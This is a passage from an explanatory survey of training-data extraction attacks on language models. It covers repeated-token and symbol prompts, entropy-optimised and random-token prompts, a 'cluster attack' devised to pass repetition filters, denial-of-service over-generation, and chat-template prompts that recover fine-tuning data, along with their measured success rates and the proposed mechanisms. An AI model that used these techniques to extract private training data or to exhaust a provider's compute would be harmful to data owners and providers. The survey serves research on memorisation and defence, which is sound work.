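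With no prompt, or with one common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did under the prefix attack. OLMo 3 reproduced more, and its longest copied stretch averaged 53.4 tokens without a prompt, twice the average under the prefix attack.

If a model can leak as much from an empty prompt as from the opening of a real document, a string of braces may work because it gives the model no task, rather than because of its links with JSON files. A good test of whether those links matter would compare symbols, letters and an empty prompt on the same model, counting only confirmed leaks.

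Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot cannot really send an empty prompt, because the chat template always surrounds their message. A string of symbols may be the closest they can get. The template still strongly influences the response. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open-weight chat models short prompts that named no topic. With the usual template, the models often briefly asked what the user wanted, but without it they wrote long texts on a wide range of subjects.

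Kwon and Zou's main experiment omitted the template and used 36 prompts in six styles, one of which consisted only of punctuation. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 256,000 texts, roughly a sixth of them from punctuation alone. This is the largest recent body of output from prompts of this type, but they studied topics and repetition and did not measure how much text the models had copied.

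Kwon and Zou did find some personal information. They used search patterns for social media accounts and email addresses, and estimate the rate at 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen in passages where the model had begun to repeat itself. Many of the links were invalid or invented, but one Llama output contained links to a Facebook and an Instagram account that both worked when they checked them in January 2026. A DeepSeek output followed the layout of a known collection of ChatGPT conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had memorised a conversation or made one up in the same style.

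### Guessing what a model was trained on

One by-product of the attack is a way to estimate the make-up of a training corpus. Developers often keep this secret because the mixture of code, web text, books and other sources affects how well a model performs. Bai and colleagues inferred what each model had trained on from the text it produced in response to symbols. If the outputs were a random sample of the corpus, a model that produced code 20% of the time would have trained on about 20% code.

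Leaked text is a biased sample of the training data. Models memorise repeated passages far more readily than those that occur once, so licences, boilerplate and famous texts are overrepresented. The prompt also affects the subject of the leaked text. Kwon and Zou found that mathematics and programming ranked near the top after punctuation-only prompts, while prompts written like the start of an article led more often to medicine and biology. A prompt made of braces will probably produce even more code, so an estimate based on it would exaggerate the amount of code in the corpus.

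Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, used a cleaner method and compared its results with known answers. They prompted 92 base models with only the start-of-text marker and sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each according to the model's own probabilities. A language model then sorted the texts into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing. To check the sorting, a person independently classified 300 documents. The two agreed well, scoring 0.746 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

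Where developers had documented their training data, the estimates followed the real proportions closely. For web content, the correlation was 0.916 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Finer features, such as sentence length and grammatical structure, matched less well. The high correlation means that models trained on a larger share of web data tended to produce more web-like text, but the estimated share for any one model could still be consistently too high or too low.

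The approach of Liu and colleagues differs from the symbol attack in two important ways. They used no symbols that could steer the subject, and they tested base models, which had not yet learned to behave as assistants. Later training can change what a model writes when left to itself. The results of Kwon and Zou show how far chat models can differ:

| Model family | What stood out in its unprompted text |
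|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | programming 27.1%, mathematics 24.6% |
| Llama | literature 9.1%, the least technical content |
| DeepSeek | religion 4.6%, more than any other family |
| Qwen | many multiple-choice exam questions |

The more plausible explanation is that the later stages of GPT-OSS's training concentrated on mathematics and programming, since these subjects are unlikely to have made up half of OpenAI's pre-training data. Kwon and Zou similarly suggest that Qwen produces exam questions because its training used them heavily. Such text can therefore reveal something about a developer's choices, but an outsider cannot easily tell which stage of training it came from.

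The absence of a topic from a model's output is even weaker evidence about its training data. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest rate of any family, yet Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse than the others on tests of legal knowledge. A model may have been trained on a lot of text about a subject that it rarely writes about unprompted.

### Outputs that do not stop

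The other by-product is very long output. Symbol prompts sometimes made a model write until it reached the maximum length the software allowed. Providers pay for the computing time for every token, so an attacker who can reliably cause such replies could slow a service down or run up its bills, which researchers call a denial-of-service attack. Long replies also give a memorised passage more chances to appear.

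Asking a chat model for endless text usually fails. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test of seven models with five kinds of request, such as repeating something, counting, or writing a very long article. The average reply stayed under 2,000 tokens, and most models refused the request or stopped early. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on longer examples, its replies to requests for repetition grew longer, which supports the view that chat models learn when to end a reply from the examples in their later training.

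A string of symbols contains no task to finish, so the model has no clear point at which to stop and may fall into a loop. Kwon and Zou found loops in 6.8% of their texts, defining a loop as a phrase of at least ten characters repeated at least five times in a row and filling at least 5% of the text. More than 96% of these loops continued until the text reached the length limit. Loops appeared in 10.3% of texts from Qwen models and 1.9% of texts from DeepSeek models.

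Prompts can produce long output without symbols, however. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of prompt on three small open-weight models, one chat model (Phi-3) and two base models. They measured the length of each reply as a multiple of the model's context window, the amount of text the model is designed to handle at once. A value of 1 means the reply was as long as the window, and they let each reply run to four times that length. The table gives the averages.

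| Prompt | Phi-3 mini | Llama 2 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Requests to repeat, count or write at length | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Requests never to stop | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Three to seven random words | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Short word sequences found by automated search | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

On both base models, a few random words produced longer replies than a direct request for endless text. Llama 2's replies to random words averaged about 1,700 tokens. An automated search for the worst sequences nearly tripled that effect on Phi-3 but added little on Llama 2 and nothing on DeepSeek-Coder. Manu and colleagues limited both the random prompts and the search to English words, so their results do not show whether symbols would have a stronger or weaker effect.

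They trained a second program to write prompts that make a model's replies as long as possible. Its prompts raised the average reply of Llama 2 7B, a base model, from 1,477 to 8,342 tokens, and 28.7% of the replies reached the limit of 16,384. On Llama 2-Chat 13B the average rose from 369 to 2,055 tokens, but no reply reached the limit.

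## Why meaningless input brings out memorised text

Repeated words and strings of symbols have drawn memorised text out of ChatGPT, though most of the documents were unrelated to the prompt. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token affects a model much as an end-of-document token does. Yona and colleagues, in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace the effect of repetition to the way a model recognises the first token of its input. Ko and colleagues link leaks to points where a model's next-token predictions are very uncertain.

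A full explanation has to cover both why the model abandons its task and why it then copies text from its training data. The evidence on the first question is much better.

### Repetition as a substitute for the end-of-document token

Nasr and colleagues suggested in 2023 that word repetition "may simulate" the end-of-document token, which makes a model start a new text. They presented this as speculation and invited others to investigate.

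Their experiment used LLaMA 7B, an open-weight base model, and compared its internal state at different points in the input. LLaMA is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, so it keeps a long list of numbers, called a representation, for each token and updates it layer by layer. In an attention layer, the model computes a query for the current token and a key for every token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the model gives that token when it gathers information. The weights add up to 1.

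Nasr and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B one token repeated many times. At each position, they compared the last layer's attention query with the query at the start-of-text marker, LLaMA's counterpart to OpenAI's end-of-document token. The two quickly became more similar with more repetitions, which did not happen with ordinary text sampled from the model. A model computes its predictions from its final representations, so the team argued that after many repetitions the model predicts the next token much as it would at the start of a document.

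However, the experiment shows the resemblance in LLaMA 7B, which diverged without printing training data. A resemblance also does not prove that one state causes the other. Nasr and colleagues left the hypothesis out of the 2025 version of their paper and called for research into why divergence occurs.

If the hypothesis is right, a prompt made of real end-of-text tokens should bring out at least as much memorised text as a repeated word. Ko and colleagues tried both on Llama 2 70B. The real tokens did better, with four exact copies in 500 replies against one, but random tokens produced more than ten times as many as either. The test is a little unfair to the hypothesis, because developers place a single marker between documents, so a long string of them is also unusual input. Some models also reproduce a good deal of training text from a fresh start, as OLMo 3 did when it received no prompt.

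The hypothesis may therefore explain how ChatGPT abandoned its task, but not how much it then copied. If the model had merely gone back to continuing text, it should have leaked about as much as its base model. But under attack, gpt-3.5-turbo leaked about three times as much as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the nearest available stand-in for that base model.

### How a model recognises the first token

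The second explanation starts from the attention sink, the first token of an input, which can absorb most of a model's attention. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the effect in a small model from 2019, using 300 inputs of 40 tokens each. The first position received 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of the input, compared with about 3% under an even split.

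The sink matters for fluency. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues found it while trying to save memory by keeping only a model's most recent tokens. The model's predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were discarded, and keeping four of them restored its performance. Researchers still disagree about the sink's purpose. Some think a model uses it as a null position when no token is relevant, and others think the model stores information there for later use.

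The first token is suited to this role because of causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token takes in nothing from other tokens, while every later token can draw on it. This makes it a stable place for surplus attention.

Yona and colleagues worked out how this happens inside Llama 2 7B. The process has two stages, followed by the sink itself:

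- In the first attention layer, queries and keys interact so that a token gives weight to tokens other than itself. The first token has no others to draw on, so all its weight falls on itself, and its output looks different from that of every later token. One neuron in the next part of the network separates first tokens from the rest perfectly.
- In the second layer, two "sink neurons" respond to this difference and add very large values to the first token's representation.
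- Later layers then give that token a great deal of attention, because its representation is so large.

To check that the sink neurons were responsible, the team set the neurons' output to zero, and the unusually large representation shrank. They also found sink neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral, but the behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to Llama 2.

### Why the model mistakes a repeated token for the first one

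The first layer detects tokens that have no different tokens to attend to, rather than position as such. A token in a long run of identical tokens is in nearly the same situation.

A simplified version of the team's proof shows why. An attention layer adds to each token's vector a weighted average of the vectors up to that point. Call the repeated token's vector *v*. If the token stands alone, the average is *v* and the result is 2*v*. Now put *k* other tokens, with vectors *u₁* to *uₖ*, in front of it and repeat it *n* times. The result for the last copy is

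*2v + a₁(u₁ − v) + … + aₖ(uₖ − v)*

where *a₁* to *aₖ* are the attention weights on the tokens in front. No weight can exceed a fixed constant divided by *n*, so the extra terms fade as the repetitions accumulate, and doubling *n* halves the most they can contribute. In the limit, the last copy has the same representation as a token standing alone. The team extends the result from one layer to a whole transformer.

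They also tested it on Llama 2 with a short phrase followed by 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". The first attention layer's output for the repeated tokens approached its output for the same token alone. The sink neurons then respond to the repeated tokens as they would to a real first token, and later layers give those tokens too much attention. Since attention weights add up to 1, less attention remains for the rest of the input, including the instruction.

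The proof also suggests why the attack on ChatGPT worked only with one-token words, which Nasr and colleagues could not explain. When the repeated word has two tokens, the average is a mixture of two vectors and does not converge to either token's vector, so the run does not resemble a first token.

In the limit described by the proof, the model behaves as if its whole input were the single word "poem". This differs slightly from starting a fresh document, because after an end-of-document token the model would ignore the word. The attention-sink account fits better here, because passages from novels and poems tended to come from ChatGPT prompts containing "book" or "poem".

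The number of repetitions needed to create a sink varies widely.

| Model | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

These numbers don't fit the attack well. ChatGPT often diverged after fewer than 200 repetitions, and the team's example from Pythia 12B, an open model, used 50. A token's representation grows gradually with repetition, so a partial sink may be enough to disrupt a model. To settle this, researchers would need to record, for the same model, when the sink appears and when the model diverges. Some tokens, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", produced no sink in Llama 2 however often the team repeated them, so something besides repetition must also be involved.

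The mechanism also depends on how a model encodes word order. The proof covers models that use position only in computing queries and keys, as Llama does. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each token before the first layer. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the first position's vector with the second's, attention to the first token fell from 56% to under 2%. Erasing the token's identity but keeping its position had no effect. Repeated tokens in the middle of a GPT-2 input lack that first-position signal, so they should not create sinks in the same way.

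### Prompts without repetition, and a patch

A provider could reject long runs of one token, so Yona and colleagues looked for inputs that would get past such a check. An attention layer contains many heads, each with its own queries and keys. In Llama 2, different heads handle different groups of tokens, and for many tokens one head is enough to mark a token as the first in the input. If an input consists of different tokens from one group, that head has only similar tokens to draw on and makes the same mistake as it does with one repeated token.

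One group consists mostly of fragments such as "Sch", "Com" and "Mar", and another contains ordinary words such as "elements", "description" and "September". Two tokens from the same group were enough to produce representations far larger than normal, without any repetition. The team calls this a cluster attack. The experiment shows that such prompts can create sinks, but the team did not measure how often they make a model leak, so it is unclear whether the attack is a practical way to extract data.

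The patch takes the sink neuron's value at the second input token, where the neuron is normally inactive, and uses it to replace the neuron's output at every later position, including those of generated tokens. The first token keeps its sink, which the model needs for fluent output, and no other token can acquire one through that neuron.

The team compared three patched models with the originals on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest change was a fall of 1.83 points, for Llama 1 on a test of truthfulness. Llama 2 changed by less than one point on every test. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. The team calls these losses negligible, but they are consistent. Only someone who runs the model can apply the patch, and each model needs its own version. Ran-Milo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from GPT-2. They find that models missing any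 one part of its circuit still form sinks, so a fix for one design may fail on another.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a gate in some newer designs that lets an attention head output nothing, which removes the need for an attention sink. If sinks cause divergence, repeated words should have much less effect on models with such gates. Comparing similar models with and without the gate would be a strong test of this explanation.

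The evidence linking sinks to memorised text remains weak. The team says it is unclear how sinks lead to leaks. In its main example, Pythia 12B was given 50 copies of "as" and produced a paragraph about 3D printing that paraphrases a web page in the training data. This would not count as a confirmed leak under the usual standard of 50 matching tokens. The patch removes a cause of divergence but does not remove anything the model has memorised.

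### Uncertainty before a leak

Ko and colleagues approached the problem by asking what distinguishes the few diverging replies that contain memorised text from the many that contain nonsense. They measured the entropy of the model's prediction at each token, in bits:

*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and *p* is the probability the model gives each one. If four tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.25 and the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, because the prediction is nearly certain.

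They applied this measure to 500 replies that Llama 2 70B gave to repeated-word prompts, and 78% of the replies diverged. Memorised text appeared only after entropy had risen sharply and stayed high for several tokens. When the model kept repeating the word or produced nonsense, entropy sometimes rose too, but not as far or for as long.

That observation is based on very little data, since 0.2% of 500 replies is a single exact copy. The team therefore also compared average entropy in two other attacks. They averaged over the five tokens just before the copied passage in replies with memorised text, and over the first five tokens in other replies.

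| Attack | Before memorised text | Replies without memorised text |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 6.64 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Wikipedia snippets, after fine-tuning | 7.21 bits | 3.81 bits |

An entropy of 6.64 bits is equivalent to a choice among about 100 equally likely tokens, and 6.10 bits to a choice among about 69. With random tokens, the model was therefore highly uncertain both when it went on to leak and when it did not. The gap is much wider in the other attack, at about 148 equally likely tokens against 14. The two columns compare different points in the reply, so position may explain part of the difference.

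Ko and colleagues argue that high entropy is necessary for a leak, because leaks did not seem to occur without it, but they do not claim that it is sufficient. Their argument can apply only to attacks in which the attacker does not know the training data. A model given the opening of a memorised document can complete it precisely because it assigns high probability to the text that follows, which means that entropy is low.

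A model can be very uncertain at first and then copy memorised text. When it is very uncertain, it gives many possible openings a similar probability, and some of these may begin a memorised passage. Once the passage is under way, each token makes the next one more predictable, so entropy should fall. This would also connect the entropy and attention-sink accounts, since a model that attends too much to repeated tokens has little useful context for its next prediction. But Ko and colleagues did not examine sinks, and Yona and colleagues did not track entropy, so the connection is only a plausible guess.

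### Random and optimised prompts

If uncertainty makes a model more likely to leak, prompts designed to increase that uncertainty should extract more memorised text. Ko and colleagues tested this in two ways. The simpler method draws 20 tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. The other is an automated search that changes a string of tokens step by step to raise the model's average entropy across the string. The search requires access to the model's weights but no knowledge of the training data.

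The table shows the percentage of replies that contained an exact copy of at least 50 tokens, for three base models.

| Prompt | Llama 2 70B | Llama 1 65B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word to repeat | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Repeated end-of-text tokens | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 8.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Twenty random tokens | 10.8% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Tokens optimised for entropy | 22.2% | 16.0% | 6.0% |

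On all three models, the optimised prompts caused leaks at least twice as often as random tokens did. This is the best evidence for the entropy account, because the team raised entropy deliberately and leaks increased. The search may also change other properties of the prompt, so the evidence would be stronger with a control that ran the same search with a different goal, such as low entropy.

The results for random tokens support the account less well. On Llama 2, random tokens led to 54 leaks in 500 replies, against 43 for five-word Wikipedia snippets, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. The other two models show no real difference either. The snippets are ordinary English, so on a base model meaningless input has no clear advantage over a fragment of normal text. Both leave the model free to write almost anything.

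The copied text that Ko and colleagues print is mostly public and formulaic. One reply reproduces several hundred words of an encyclopedia article on the 2010 football World Cup, and another reproduces a template from a software download site. They searched only public collections, so they could not have confirmed a leak of private text.

### Aligned models need more than confusion

Optimised prompts alone did little on aligned models. Llama 2-Chat 70B gave exact copies in 1.2% of its replies to them, the same rate as for random tokens. Ko and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the models on questions paired with answers to other questions, intending to weaken the models' alignment and confuse them. The table shows the effect on Llama 2-Chat 70B.

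| Prompt | No extra fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on mismatched answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Optimised tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The gap between 2.4% and 3.0% is three replies in 500. If copies with up to five wrong tokens also count, both kinds of prompt reach 5.4%. Most of the improvement on this model therefore came from fine-tuning, and optimising the prompt for entropy added little or nothing. Fine-tuning on correct answers gave 0.7% exact copies, so the mismatched answers seemed to matter, but the gap was smaller when near-copies counted (3.6% against 5.4%).

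The team's introduction gives rates of 22.2% and 16.0% for the base models, then a rate of up to 18.8% for Llama 3-Instruct 70B. These figures are not comparable because the base-model rates count only exact copies, while the 18.8% allows up to ten mismatched tokens in 50. The exact-copy rate for Llama 3-Instruct was 6.0%. For Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B, the introduction gives 10.6%, and the exact-copy rate was 2.8%.

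Ko and colleagues also omitted the chat template to measure the worst case. Their results therefore describe what someone with a copy of the weights could extract, not what an ordinary customer could.

### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

Some odd behaviour comes from individual tokens. A developer usually builds the tokeniser before training the model, and may use different text for each. A string can be common enough in the tokeniser's text to get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens, also called under-trained tokens, to this mismatch. The model has had too few examples to learn what such a token means, so its behaviour is hard to predict when the input contains one.

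The best-known glitch token is "SolidGoldMagikarp". According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), such tokens can make a model produce text that is repetitive, nonsensical or unrelated to the prompt, and can sometimes get past content filters. The paper's method finds them by searching for tokens that maximise the entropy of the model's predictions. Ko and colleagues also used this entropy to find prompts that make a model leak training data.

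Which tokens are under-trained depends on both the tokeniser and the model. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which use the same tokeniser, had 1,827 such tokens in common, an overlap of about 65%. Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna also share a tokeniser but had different sets. Many of these tokens are strings of letters that form no word, and others contain characters outside the basic English set.

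Under-trained tokens could contribute to leaks by confusing a model. A prompt of 20 tokens drawn with equal probability from the whole vocabulary is more likely to include rare tokens than normal writing is, and automated searches for high entropy may select them. But Ko and colleagues did not measure the effect of under-trained tokens separately. Results from the repeated-word attack do not suggest that they are needed, since the very common words "company" and "one" extracted the most text from ChatGPT. A model also cannot have memorised much text containing a token it hardly ever saw, so any leak would have to come from the confusion that the token causes, as with other meaningless input.

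Rare tokens can also give evidence about which sources a developer used. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests whether a particular dataset was used to build a tokeniser. The method measures how much of the dataset falls on rare vocabulary entries and compares the result with tokenisers built by the same procedure. If the dataset accounts for many otherwise rare entries, the developer probably used it. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the published weights of gpt-oss to argue that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. One reader objected that the size of a token's internal representation, which served as evidence, reflects several influences at once. Neither method recovers a passage of text.

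### What a filter for symbols would catch

A provider that rejects messages made up mostly of symbols would stop a long row of braces but let through "poem" repeated fifty times. If repetition works because it imitates an end-of-document token, removing typed control markers as well would not stop this attack either, since the repeated word produces the effect without any marker.

The attention-sink account implies that the number of identical tokens in a row matters more than whether they are symbols. Limiting repetition would therefore prevent more leakage than banning braces, though it would miss the cluster prompts, which are made of different words and fragments. Punctuation has a slight effect of its own. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that tokens at the boundaries of phrases and sentences receive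 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content words. That effect is much smaller than the roughly sixteenfold excess at the first position in GPT-2, so it gives little reason to treat symbols as especially risky.

If uncertainty is what matters, a filter for symbols targets the wrong thing. Random tokens are mostly words and fragments of words, and the optimised prompt that Ko and colleagues show begins with "Aires casa". A provider could instead try to reject text that a model predicts poorly. Even that would not stop the Wikipedia snippets, which look like ordinary user input and extracted about as much from the base models as random tokens did.

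## Chat-template tokens and the data used in fine-tuning

An attacker who sends a model repeated words, symbols or random tokens has little influence over which documents it reproduces. Sending the opening of a chat template gives the attacker more influence, because an aligned model usually responds by writing questions and answers like those its developer trained it on after pre-training. Some of these outputs closely match real training records.

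The likely reason is when the template's markers first appear in training. A model learns what tends to follow a token from the examples that contain it. For a common word or a brace, those examples come from trillions of tokens of every kind. But many developers introduce the chat markers only after pre-training, as Poolside did with its Laguna models, so the model learns about the user-turn marker entirely from the much smaller set of fine-tuning conversations. When the input ends with that marker, the most natural continuation is the start of another such conversation.

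Developers often guard fine-tuning data more closely than the model itself. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 but kept its fine-tuning data private. A leak mainly threatens the company's investment in the data, although the data can also contain messages that real people typed.

### Magpie and the question it left open

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAGPIE*, used chat templates to produce training data cheaply, with a method they first released in 2024. A chat model's input has three parts: an opening that marks the start of the user's turn, the user's message, and a closing piece that ends the turn and starts the assistant's. The team gave only the opening to two Llama 3 chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the models wrote the missing message. One message asked what materials to use to build a nest. The team then put each message into a complete template and had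 the same model answer it.

By repeating this, they collected three million question-and-answer pairs from the smaller model, at $0.12 per thousand, and one million from the larger, at $1.10 per thousand. Generating the three million questions took just over an hour and a half on a server with four GPUs. Over half of the larger model's questions asked for information, and the next most common types were creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. The Llama 3 8B base model, fine-tuned on the pairs, matched Meta's own chat version on some tests and did better on others, although Meta had used more than ten million examples.

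The method works even though developers usually mask the user's messages in fine-tuning, so that the model reads the question but is trained only to predict the answer. This does not directly train the model to write questions after the user-turn marker. Xu and colleagues suggested that models keep an "implicit memorization of instruction distributions" and left the matter to future research. They could not check whether any of the questions came from Meta's data, because Meta has not released it.

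### Matching a million outputs to the fine-tuning data

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2 13B. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published all of the training data. The main fine-tuning set contains about 939,000 pairs of questions and answers. The team prompted the model with the end-of-document token, the user-turn marker and a line break, and sampled one million continuations.

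They then removed special tokens, so that the template could not inflate the similarity scores, and used Google's gemini-embedding-001 to find the record, question and answer together, closest in meaning to each output. The model represents each text as a vector of length 1, and the score is the dot product of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They counted an output as memorised if its best match scored above 0.95.

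They compared this with an ordinary string measure,

*similarity = 1 − L(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|)*

where *L(A, B)* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns text *A* into text *B*, and the bars denote length in characters. Google's Gemini 2.5 report treats a score above 0.9 as approximate memorisation. By that rule, the share of memorised texts among 100,000 outputs was negligible.

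The meaning score and the string score can differ for the same pair of texts. One training record is a multiple-choice question about the value of *y* in 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = *y*, with five possible answers. OLMo 2 generated the same question with the same correct answer, 5184, and nearly the same working, but changed the four wrong answers. The meaning score was 0.986 and the string score only 0.699.

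The string measure also penalises differences in length. If an output repeats a 100-character question exactly, but the record continues with another 200 characters of options and working, the string score cannot exceed one third. Barbero and colleagues print examples with several kinds of mismatch.

| Output | How it differed from the record closest in meaning | Best meaning score | Best string score |
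|---|---|---|---|
| Value of *y* | four wrong answer options | 0.986 | 0.699 |
| Interest on a bank loan | no options or working | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Rounding to powers of two | numbers and some instructions | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| A child's height | 54 inches instead of 55, a brother instead of a sister | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| A series of equations | every equation | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The first two rows are convincing cases of recall. In the arithmetic example, both texts have lost the superscripts in the working, so 6⁴ appears as "64". A model that solved the problem afresh would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so the shared error is better evidence of recall than the score. In the last row, the surrounding text matches, including the request "Solve this plz." and a row of plus signs, but none of the equations do. The model had learned the format of the exercise, and its output reveals nothing about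 any particular equation in the training data.

Barbero and colleagues count both kinds because they define memorisation to include patterns and templates. A competitor training a similar model may find a template as useful as the original question. Their estimate that string matching undercounts extraction at least tenfold also depends on this definition. In the lay summary of *Extracting alignment data in open models*, they write that models leak "at least ten times more training data than previously believed". The outputs were the same under both measures, so the increase comes from a broader definition of a leak.

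### What the template adds

To test whether the user-turn marker mattered, the team generated 1,000 outputs with the full opening and 1,000 with only the end-of-document token. The best match in the fine-tuning set scored 0.892 on average with the full opening and 0.857 with the token alone.

The gap is larger than it looks, because this embedding model gives high scores even to loosely related texts. A question about a song by Kurt Weill scored 0.75 against a record about a song by Stephen Sondheim. An output on the length of a class project scored 0.85 against a record on the time a professor needs for marking. Two car-hire problems that scored 0.90 had the same daily rate but different drivers, distances and extra charges. The full opening therefore moved the typical output towards the fine-tuning data, as the explanation based on late-introduced markers predicts. But an average of 0.892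 corresponds to text of the same kind, and the likely copies are a minority of outputs with the highest scores.

The team also found each fine-tuning record's best score among all one million outputs. Some records were reproduced much more faithfully than others. Records were more likely to be recalled if the pre-training or mid-training data contained similar text, or if the fine-tuning set held several versions of the same problem. Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which OLMo 2 was trained on a smaller, higher-quality collection.

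### Training a new model on the outputs

Barbero and colleagues next tested whether the outputs could replace the original data. They fine-tuned two copies of the smaller OLMo 2 7B model, one on the original set and one on about 930,000 outputs that had gone through basic filtering with Gemini 2.5. The outputs were shorter, totalling about 850 million tokens compared with 1.3 billion in the original set.

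On eight standard tests, the second model scored within one percentage point of the first on three and higher on another three. It scored 78.5% on school-level word problems, compared with 73.8% for the first model. On IFE, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, it scored 50.3%, compared with 66.2%. The team suspects that the outputs included too few examples of that type. They describe the other results as comparable, but the second model also scored nearly a fifth lower on MATH, a set of harder problems, with 17.1% compared with 20.8%.

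The experiment shows that an outsider can use the template to recover much of the value of a private fine-tuning set. The result is weak evidence of memorisation, because good synthetic questions would also produce a good model. Magpie's data produced one, though nobody knew whether the data contained any of Meta's records. A fairer test would compare the extracted data with an equal amount of synthetic data from a model that had never seen the OLMo 2 fine-tuning set.

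Barbero and colleagues also conclude that in distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's outputs, the second model trains partly on the first model's training data if the first model repeats some of it. This can happen without the second model's developer intending it or knowing about it.

### Reinforcement-learning questions

Reinforcement learning should be even less likely to make a model memorise questions. The model receives a question, writes an answer and gets a reward if the answer is right. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely, and the objective does not include reproducing the question.

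Barbero and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers built by training a base model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family with reinforcement learning on a public set of questions. They prompted it with the opening of its template and collected 100,000 outputs. The model consistently wrote a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and some of the questions matched training questions word for word. One asked for the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2) and (2 + 3z). A model is very unlikely to produce those five coefficients by chance, so the exact match is much stronger evidence of recall than a high meaning score.

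The team also calculated how probable each of the 142,770 training questions was before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more probable, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. But the team did not compare them with questions left out of training. Training on mathematics might make all mathematics questions more probable, so the results don't show whether the probability of the training questions rose more than that of unused ones.

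As with OLMo 2, the outputs could replace the original data. The team trained a Qwen 2.5 base model on 57,000 questions, extracted 100,000 outputs from it, filtered them and trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of them. This second model recovered most of the first model's performance on four mathematics tests.

### How a model could learn masked questions

Barbero and colleagues offer a possible answer to the puzzle that Magpie raised. Let θ stand for the model's weights, Q for a question and A for its answer. A training step changes the weights in the direction that makes the answer more probable:

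*θ′ = θ + η ∇ log P(A | Q)*

where η is the size of the step and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. If the step is small, the log-probability of the question itself changes by approximately

*η ∇ log P(A | Q) · ∇ log P(Q)*

This is positive when the two directions have a positive dot product, in which case training the model to answer a question also makes it more likely to write that question. That seems plausible when the question and answer share numbers and vocabulary, but the team presents the argument as speculation and did not measure the two directions.

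A simpler explanation is that the model had memorised many of the questions before fine-tuning, and the template elicits them. Pre-training does not mask any tokens, and the OLMo 2 records that the model reproduced most faithfully tended to have similar text in the earlier training data. The same could be true of Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose base model may have been trained on web pages containing some of the questions. The OLMo 2 data is public, so researchers could search the earlier collections for the records that the model recalled best. Faithful recall of records that appear only in the fine-tuning set would count against this explanation.

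Later training can also make data that a model memorised earlier easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on unrelated facts made the open-weight model Qwen3-8B reveal more of the personal details it had memorised. Extraction of decoys stayed flat, so the model was not simply more likely to produce any personal detail.

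When developers do not mask the user's messages, the model learns them directly. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two diffusion language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. They trained the models on both sides of 10,000 conversations in a chat template. An attacker who knew a reply could then recover the message that prompted it.

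### Recall or resemblance

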